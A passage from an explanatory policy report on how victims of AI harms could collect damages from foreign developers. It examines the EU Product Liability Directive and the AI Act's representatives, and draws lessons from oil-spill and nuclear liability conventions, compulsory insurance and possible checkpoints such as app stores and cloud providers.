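The American developer's Irish subsidiary supplies the service to Europeans, so it would probably count as the importer. A German judgment can be enforced in Ireland without a separate Irish ruling. If the subsidiary had too little money, the claimant could also try to collect from the parent in the United States, where courts often enforce foreign awards of damages.

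The company behind the Chinese app may ignore the case and lose by default. But the man would then have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the German judgment, and the court might refuse.

Because the German firm offers its own adviser, it counts as the manufacturer of the finished product and is liable for defects in the model too. Whether the claimant is paid depends on the firm's assets and insurance. The model's licence may still prevent the firm from recovering the compensation from the developer. Januschewsky, who builds software, thinks the new liability matters more to small software firms than the AI Act does.

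If his chance of winning under the old rules would have been only 20%, the directive doubles his expected award in every version. The expected award rises from €38,000 to €76,000 against the American developer, but only from €2,000 to €4,000 against the Chinese company, and suing the Chinese company would probably still cost more than that. Easier proof gives a developer a strong reason to be careful only if the victim can also collect the award.

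### Software that nobody imports

According to EUbusiness, the new rules will give every victim a company inside the EU to sue. This is nearly true for physical goods, since somebody has to bring a toaster into Europe and deliver it. But a Chinese company can supply an app to Germans from a server in Hangzhou without anyone in Europe handling it.

The company might then be its own importer, because the directive's definition does not require an importer to be in the EU, and the victim would gain no extra defendant. A cloud company is unlikely to be a fulfilment service provider, since the definition describes people who store, pack and send parcels. A lawyer could argue that an app store "warehouses" and "dispatches" files, but that reading is far from the words' ordinary meaning.

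The app store would face a greater risk of liability if a court treated it as a distributor, which the directive defines as anyone in the supply chain, other than the manufacturer or importer, who makes a product available on the market. The store could then escape liability only by naming a liable company in the EU or another distributor that supplied it. If neither existed, the store would have to pay, even if it named the Chinese developer. Apple and Google would reply that they are only platforms, and since their stores show the developer's name, consumers are unlikely to think that the stores make the apps.

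Even an uncertain claim against a store would help the man in Leipzig. If there were a 40% chance that a court treated the store as a distributor, and he then had a 95% chance of collecting, his overall chance of being paid would rise from 2% to about 16%. App stores would also have a reason to demand that foreign developers appoint someone in the EU. None of this would help a victim who used the company's website.

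### The AI Act's representative

The authorised representative required by article 54 of the AI Act could be the missing defendant, although the article does not make the representative liable to injured users. A provider of general-purpose models from outside the EU must appoint one in writing before it places a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

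The Product Liability Directive may do so. It defines an authorised representative as anyone established in the EU who has a manufacturer's written mandate to act for it "in relation to specified tasks". The tasks do not have to concern product safety, and the recitals mention representatives appointed under EU legislation more generally, so a representative under article 54 seems to fit the definition.

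The representative could object that it agreed to handle paperwork about a model, not to guarantee an app. But the model is at least a component of the app, and the directive also covers representatives of foreign component makers. The victim seems to have the better argument, though no court has ruled on the question. A claim against a representative appointed under the GDPR, like DeepSeek's in Vienna, would be harder because that role concerns personal data.

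Victims who win this argument might still recover little. If 50 people each suffered €200,000 of damage and the representative had €500,000, they would recover 5% of what it owed them. Neither law requires a representative to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance. Representatives that realise they may be liable could demand a deposit or insurance from the developer, which would help victims and give the developer a reason to be careful. Others might set up a separate company with almost no assets for each client.

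Article 54 also requires the representative to resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking its duties under the Act. The rule stops representatives from covering for developers that break the law, but it could leave Europe without a local defendant for later versions of a dangerous model. It is unclear whether a former representative would remain liable for earlier versions.

The Act requires foreign companies to appoint a representative for general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems, but not for every app built on somebody else's model. If a developer fails to appoint a required representative, the Commission can fine it or restrict the model's access to the market. The fine could be as hard to collect as those against Clearview, and neither measure would compensate anyone already injured.

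### The AI Act's reach and the ways round it

As well as providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, article 2 of the AI Act covers businesses in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign providers and business users of a system if people use its output in the EU. Yew and colleagues describe how companies might earn money from Europe while arguing that they are outside this reach:

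- **Put a person in between.** A model abroad gives its output to a person there, who uses it to make a decision about someone in Europe. The company argues that only a human decision reached the EU.
- **Put ordinary software in between.** An AI system abroad labels the speech, pictures and sound in a video. A simple program, also abroad, combines the labels into one tag for European users to search. The company argues that the tag is not AI output.
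- **Move the computers.** A business runs its AI on servers outside the EU. Google tried a similar defence in Illinois, arguing that the state's biometric privacy law did not apply to what happened on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, since Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

The Act's drafters anticipated some of this. Recital 22 extends the rules to foreign companies that intend people to use a system's output in the EU, partly to prevent circumvention. Moving servers also seems unlikely to help much, because the Act's reach under article 2 depends on where a business is established and where people use the output.

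Human intermediaries are more plausible for decisions about loans or jobs than for chatbots. A reviewer who earned €15 an hour and checked 30 answers an hour would add €0.50 to the cost of each answer, or €500,000 a day for a chatbot that gives Europeans a million answers a day. Using an intermediary could still weaken an injured person's claim under both laws. If a doctor in Serbia consults a model and then emails her own advice to a patient in Leipzig, the patient has received a service rather than a product and would probably have to prove that the doctor was careless.

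### Open-source software in the two laws

The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, have a prohibited use or fall under its transparency rules. Developers of openly released general-purpose models need not appoint an EU representative and are excused from some documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. By the usual method of estimation, training the model on which DeepSeek built R1 took about a third as many.

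The Product Liability Directive has a narrower exception, for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally qualify. Under the recitals, a free release can still be commercial, for example if the developer collects personal data in return and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. The recitals do not specify whether publishing weights to attract customers to a paid service is commercial, though it appears to be.

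The two exceptions have different conditions. A Chinese company that publishes a model below the systemic-risk threshold may be liable under the directive because its release was commercial, yet need no representative under the AI Act. A victim would have a valid claim against the developer but might find nobody in Europe to pay it. If a German firm has built a product on the model, the victim can sue that firm instead, even if the developer is exempt.

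Yew and colleagues also warn of "open-washing", in which a company claims the AI Act's exemption while contributing little that others can use. It might restrict the licence, withhold documentation or, most worryingly for victims, publish a model without its safety filters.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. The proposal would have made it easier to sue under each country's ordinary rules on fault, including for harms such as discrimination that the Product Liability Directive does not cover. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output.

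The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The proposal is now being debated again. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps its withdrawal left. In October another Socialist, Alex Agius Saliba, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody praises a phone charger as innovative when it blows up at home, and that its manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Her comparison with AI is a little unfair, because the Product Liability Directive covers exploding chargers and now also covers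 software that injures people. Her stronger proposal is a law that also covers testing and development, which would address incidents like OpenAI's in Australia. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force. Waiting to see how two new laws work before adding a third has some merit. But the AI Act mainly gives powers to regulators, and its fines do not go to victims. Under the Product Liability Directive, a breach of the AI Act's safety rules may help an injured person prove a defect, but it does not help someone who lost a job or their savings.

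The 2022 proposal, if revived, would help such people prove their cases, but it contained no equivalent of article 8. A German who lost €50,000 by following a Chinese app's financial advice might win more easily but still have no one in Europe to collect damages from.

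## Oil tankers under foreign flags: liability that follows the ship

The EU's new directive is meant to ensure that victims can sue a company inside the market. International law on oil spills has a simpler rule, which requires a foreign shipowner to buy insurance before its tanker may use a port and lets victims claim directly from the insurer.

Shipowners can register ships in countries where they do no other business. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register nearly half of the world's merchant tonnage, but most spills reach other countries' coasts. In March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a tanker flying the Liberian flag, ran aground off Cornwall and spilled about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil. Its owner had its office in Bermuda. Britain could serve legal papers only when one of the owner's other tankers called at Singapore, and it eventually shared a £3m settlement with France.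 Governments agreed on the first oil-spill liability convention in 1969.

### How the convention works

The current version is the 1992 Civil Liability Convention. IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), from the intergovernmental body that compensates spill victims, gives the full text. The convention works as follows:

1. The ship's registered owner is liable for pollution damage in a member state's territory or waters, even if nobody was careless. The few exceptions include war, sabotage and extreme natural events. Victims generally can't sue the crew, the operator or the company that chartered the ship.
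2. The convention caps what the owner owes for one spill, at between about $6m and $123m depending on the ship's size. An owner who caused the damage deliberately or recklessly loses the cap.
3. The owner of a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance or a bank guarantee up to the cap.
4. A member state certifies the insurance, and the ship carries the certificate. Each member must ensure that every such tanker using its ports is insured, whatever flag it flies.
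5. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which can't refuse to pay because the owner is bankrupt.
6. Only the courts of the states that suffered the damage, or took steps to prevent it there, can hear claims.
7. All members must enforce the resulting judgment without trying the case again, unless the claimant obtained it by fraud or the defendant had no fair chance to respond.

Because of the port check, owners gain little by changing flags. A ship from a country outside the convention still needs insurance to unload in Rotterdam. If its owner is judgment-proof, victims can collect from the insurer up to the cap.

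A second treaty, the 1992 Fund Convention, provides more money for large spills and pays when the owner can't. Anyone in a member state who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year must contribute. This applies wherever the ship loaded the oil, and the Fund sets the levy each year to cover the payments it expects to make (IOPC Funds, 2025). The Fund brings the total available for one spill to about $279m, including whatever the owner or insurer pays. States can also join a Supplementary Fund, which raises the total to about $1bn. More than 120 states belong to the main Fund.

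### One spill: the Hebei Spirit

In December 2007 a drifting crane barge hit the Hebei Spirit, a Hong Kong-flagged tanker anchored off South Korea, and nearly 11,000 tonnes of crude oil escaped. The tanker's owner was liable even though the barge had run into its ship.

| Stage | Korean won |
|---|---|
| Victims claimed | about 4,230bn |
| Korean courts accepted | about 433bn |
| The owner's insurer paid, up to the cap | about 187bn |
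| The Fund added, up to its own limit | about 135bn |
| Accepted losses still unpaid | about 111bn |

The courts accepted only a tenth of the sum claimed, partly because many small fishing and tourism businesses had poor records of their income. The first court took more than five years to assess the claims. The insurer and the Fund covered about three quarters of the accepted losses, and South Korea passed a special law to help with the rest. In 2010 South Korea joined the Supplementary Fund, whose higher limit would have covered all the accepted losses.

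The system also handles very small claims. After the tanker Princess Empress sank off the Philippines in 2023, IOPC Funds (2025) report that 34,063 claims had been paid and 3,512 rejected. Few of these claimants could have afforded to sue a shipowner. The Fund also compensates fishers and hotels for lost income even if the oil damaged nothing they owned. Ordinary courts are often reluctant to award compensation in such cases.

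### Why there are fewer spills

ITOPF, a body that shipowners fund to respond to spills, counted about 25 tanker spills a year of more than 700 tonnes in the 1970s and fewer than two a year in the 2010s, although ships carried more oil in the 2010s.

It is hard to tell how much liability contributed to the fall in tanker spills. The steepest fall came between the 1970s and the 1980s, just after the first liability conventions took effect. But governments were also introducing stricter rules on tanker design and crew training at the time, and the oil trade shrank in the early 1980s. Double hulls came later, and Yip, Talley and Jin estimated in 2011 that they reduce the oil spilled in a tanker accident by 62% on average. Satellite navigation and port inspections also helped.

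Liability probably helped mainly through insurers, who can refuse to cover a badly maintained ship. But no one has convincingly separated this effect from those of other factors. The record is good evidence that compulsory insurance gets victims paid, and much weaker evidence that it prevents accidents.

### The shadow fleet

Since Western countries restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022, a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance has grown to carry it. One estimate, in FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026), puts the fleet at about 1,000 ships, or 15–20% of the world's tankers. *Ensuring an ecological disaster* (2024), from CREA, a think tank that tracks Russian energy exports, gave the ships' average age as 17 years and found that they often had inadequate liability insurance or none.

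Some ships also lack valid registration. As of December 2026, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, had identified 587 vessels of all kinds flying false flags (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*).

The Caroline Bezengi case was about as bad as it could be for victims. The 25-year-old tanker was carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian oil to India when it reported trouble off Yemen on 8 June 2026, after an apparent blast. It ran aground in an Omani nature reserve on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that its last registered owner, a Marshall Islands company, had dissolved in February. Cameroon, whose flag the ship claimed, had suspended its international register, also in February, after finding that two fraudulent websites were issuing its flag. No recognised Western insurer covered the ship.

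The Fund is meant to pay when an owner and insurer can't, but it told Reuters that it would not contribute because the incident was being treated as an "act of war" (MarineLink, *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline*, 2026). Nobody had claimed an attack. Under the Fund Convention, the Fund has to prove that an act of war caused the damage, so Oman could challenge the refusal in its own courts. One estimate put the cleanup cost at $200m to $500m, and by August Oman was largely paying for the work itself (Sellers, *A sanctioned tanker is rotting off Oman's coast*, 2026). In early December, Oman's emergency committee was still discussing how to unload the wreck (Times of Oman, *NCEM holds a meeting to discuss cases of environmental pollution*, 2026).

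The convention has three weaknesses that such ships exploit. A tanker can pass a country's coast without entering its ports, as the Caroline Bezengi did. A port that wants cheap oil has little reason to turn a ship away. And members must accept each other's certificates, so a state that doubts an insurer can only ask the issuing state to consult. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the Marshall Islands forcibly dissolved one insurer while a tanker it covered was aground off Indonesia with about a million barrels on board. Comité Maritime International's *The IOPC Funds* reports that the Fund's director has urged members to check insurers and certificates properly. Several delegations feared that the shadow fleet could strain the Fund's finances.

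Enforcement at sea has had some effect. FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026) reports that the number of shadow vessels under false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026. European authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in the first half of the year. But CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) found that 107 vessels had joined the Russian register since January 2025. Those ships now have a genuine flag, though victims may still struggle to collect from a sanctioned Russian insurer.

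### Nuclear accidents

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make a nuclear plant's operator strictly liable for accidents, and generally send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Under the Paris system, the operator's insurance provides at least €700m, the country's government adds €500m, and the member states together add €300m. The Vienna Convention lets each country set more of the limits itself.

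Tran notes that the two systems operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a member country of one did not automatically create liability to victims in a member country of the other. China and the United States belong to neither system, though the United States has joined a third convention.

A country's absence from the liability conventions matters more for reactors than for tankers. A French port can refuse an uninsured Liberian ship, but France can't check the insurance of a reactor that stays in a country outside the conventions. AI services resemble tankers if the developer needs something that the victim's country controls; otherwise they resemble reactors.

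### What could act as the port?

Tran considers strict liability, shared funds and making a single party responsible as possible models for AI, but deliberately does not propose a specific system. In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposed making frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for catastrophic AI incidents and requiring them to insure against those incidents. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for governments to force AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance.

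To make such a duty work across borders, governments would need somewhere to check the insurance. There are four main candidates:

| Checkpoint | When it would ask for a certificate | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Before renting out computers for a large training run or a popular service | Developers with their own data centres, and hosts in countries that don't check |
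| App stores | Before listing an app | Websites and apps that come with a phone |
| Payment companies | Before handling subscriptions | Free services and disguised payments |
| Government licences to operate | Before a developer offers a service in the country | Developers that ignore the law and have nothing there to lose |

Australia could include proof of insurance in its planned conditions for operating there. OpenAI and Google would comply because they want Australian customers, but victims can usually seek compensation from those companies already. The insurance would help most in a catastrophe whose damages exceeded what even a rich developer could pay.

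App stores and payment companies would make a bigger difference for smaller foreign developers that sell to the public. The man in Leipzig who had almost no chance of collecting from a Chinese app company would have an insurer to claim from. For this to help, the insurer would need assets in Europe, and European regulators would have to be free to reject certificates they didn't trust, a safeguard the oil convention lacks. A business like ClothOff, which already disguises its payments, would probably ignore the requirement.

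None of these checkpoints would have applied to OpenAI's agents in June, because the agents reached the Australian websites without offering a service in Australia. To make developers insure their testing, either the country where they test would have to require it, or other countries would have to make it a condition of selling other products in their markets.

### Weights that pass no port

An insurance requirement is even harder to enforce for models with downloadable weights. A government could require developers to insure a model before publishing it, and the main download sites could ask for the certificate. But a developer could publish the files elsewhere, and once people have copies, there is no later point at which to check for insurance. A yearly policy also fits badly with a model that might cause harm for many years after its developer has closed.

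Governments could instead require insurance from businesses that run open-weight models for customers. That would protect a patient who used the Spanish medication adviser, but not the victim of a criminal running the same model at home.

A fund could compensate that victim. Oil receivers pay into the Fund because governments can find them more easily than shipowners, and governments could likewise charge large buyers of AI services or the cloud companies that supply them. If such buyers in the member countries spent $500bn a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $500m. Victims could claim without finding the developer, though they would still have to show that an AI model caused the harm. The levy would improve a victim's chance of being paid, but it would not change the collection probability, because an unreachable developer would still pay nothing. Businesses that use safe models would also end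 up paying for harm done by unsafe ones.

### Who would insure, and at what price?

Most large shipowners insure each other through mutual associations, which share their largest claims with one another. Frontier developers could do something similar, although there are few of them and one flaw might affect several at once. American nuclear operators pool their liability despite the same difficulty. Each buys $500m of insurance, and if an accident anywhere in the country costs more, each must also contribute up to about $160m per reactor. If ten AI developers each agreed to contribute $1.5bn after an accident, the pool could cover $15bn. Each would have a financial reason to monitor the others' safety practices, but as rivals they would be reluctant to share the details.

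Ordinary insurers are starting to cover smaller AI losses, and Tran mentions policies for chatbot errors from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. AI catastrophes are much harder to price because insurers have no past cases from which to estimate their frequency. Nuclear insurers had the same problem in the 1950s, so they limited their cover to about $60m per reactor, and the American government guaranteed more. Tran warns that similar guarantees for AI could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits, and could even start a race to the bottom in regulation. The case for public money is weaker for AI than it was for vaccines, where governments wanted rapid production and international schemes compensated people for injuries without proof of fault.

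Poor pricing also weakens deterrence. In the earlier example of a $1m precaution against a $100m harm, if an insurer covers the whole harm but charges careful and careless developers the same premium, the precaution saves the developer nothing. The insurer has to check whether the developer has taken the precaution, and either lower the premium for it or make it a condition of cover. Trout expects insurers to do this, as nuclear insurers have. That is plausible for checking security and testing procedures, but less so for predicting whether a new model will behave dangerously.

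Legal caps make insurance easier to buy, but they weaken the incentive just as small assets do. With a $60m limit, the developer would drop the same precaution even if victims always collected. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases if the same conduct could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. That would restore some of the incentive, though courts would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened.

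Making only one company liable has drawbacks too. Tran points out that in AI, the company nearest the victim may be a small start-up that can't bear the risk. The frontier developer is usually richer and better able to fix the model. But if the developer alone had to pay, the Spanish firm would have less reason to ask a pharmacist to check its adviser's answers. Germany and Austria objected to the same feature of the Paris Convention because it let other careless parties escape liability. Oil law has an exception for recklessness, and French courts used it to make the oil company Total pay after the tanker Erika sank off Brittany in 1999.

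Any AI scheme would also have to define which harms count. Oil on a beach is visible, and investigators can often match it to a ship. Bad advice, bias and false information are much harder to trace to a model. A scheme could reasonably start with deaths, physical injuries and cyberattacks by a developer's own agents, and leave the rest to ordinary courts.

### Rivalry between states

Tran expects competition between the United States and China to make a global agreement difficult, because each wants its own developers to stay ahead and distrusts the other's reports. Minimum insurance requirements could also exclude developers from poorer countries with weak insurance markets.

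But the oil system doesn't depend on every powerful country joining. The United States belongs to neither oil convention and has its own liability law, yet American tankers still need insurance to unload in member countries. The EU, Britain, Japan and Australia could similarly require proof of insurance from every developer that sells there, without the United States or China ratifying a treaty.

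The US government might retaliate, as it has threatened to do over other European rules on American technology companies. A government that wanted a developer's data centre might also be tempted to accept a worthless certificate, just as one that wants cheap oil can accept a worthless certificate from a tanker.
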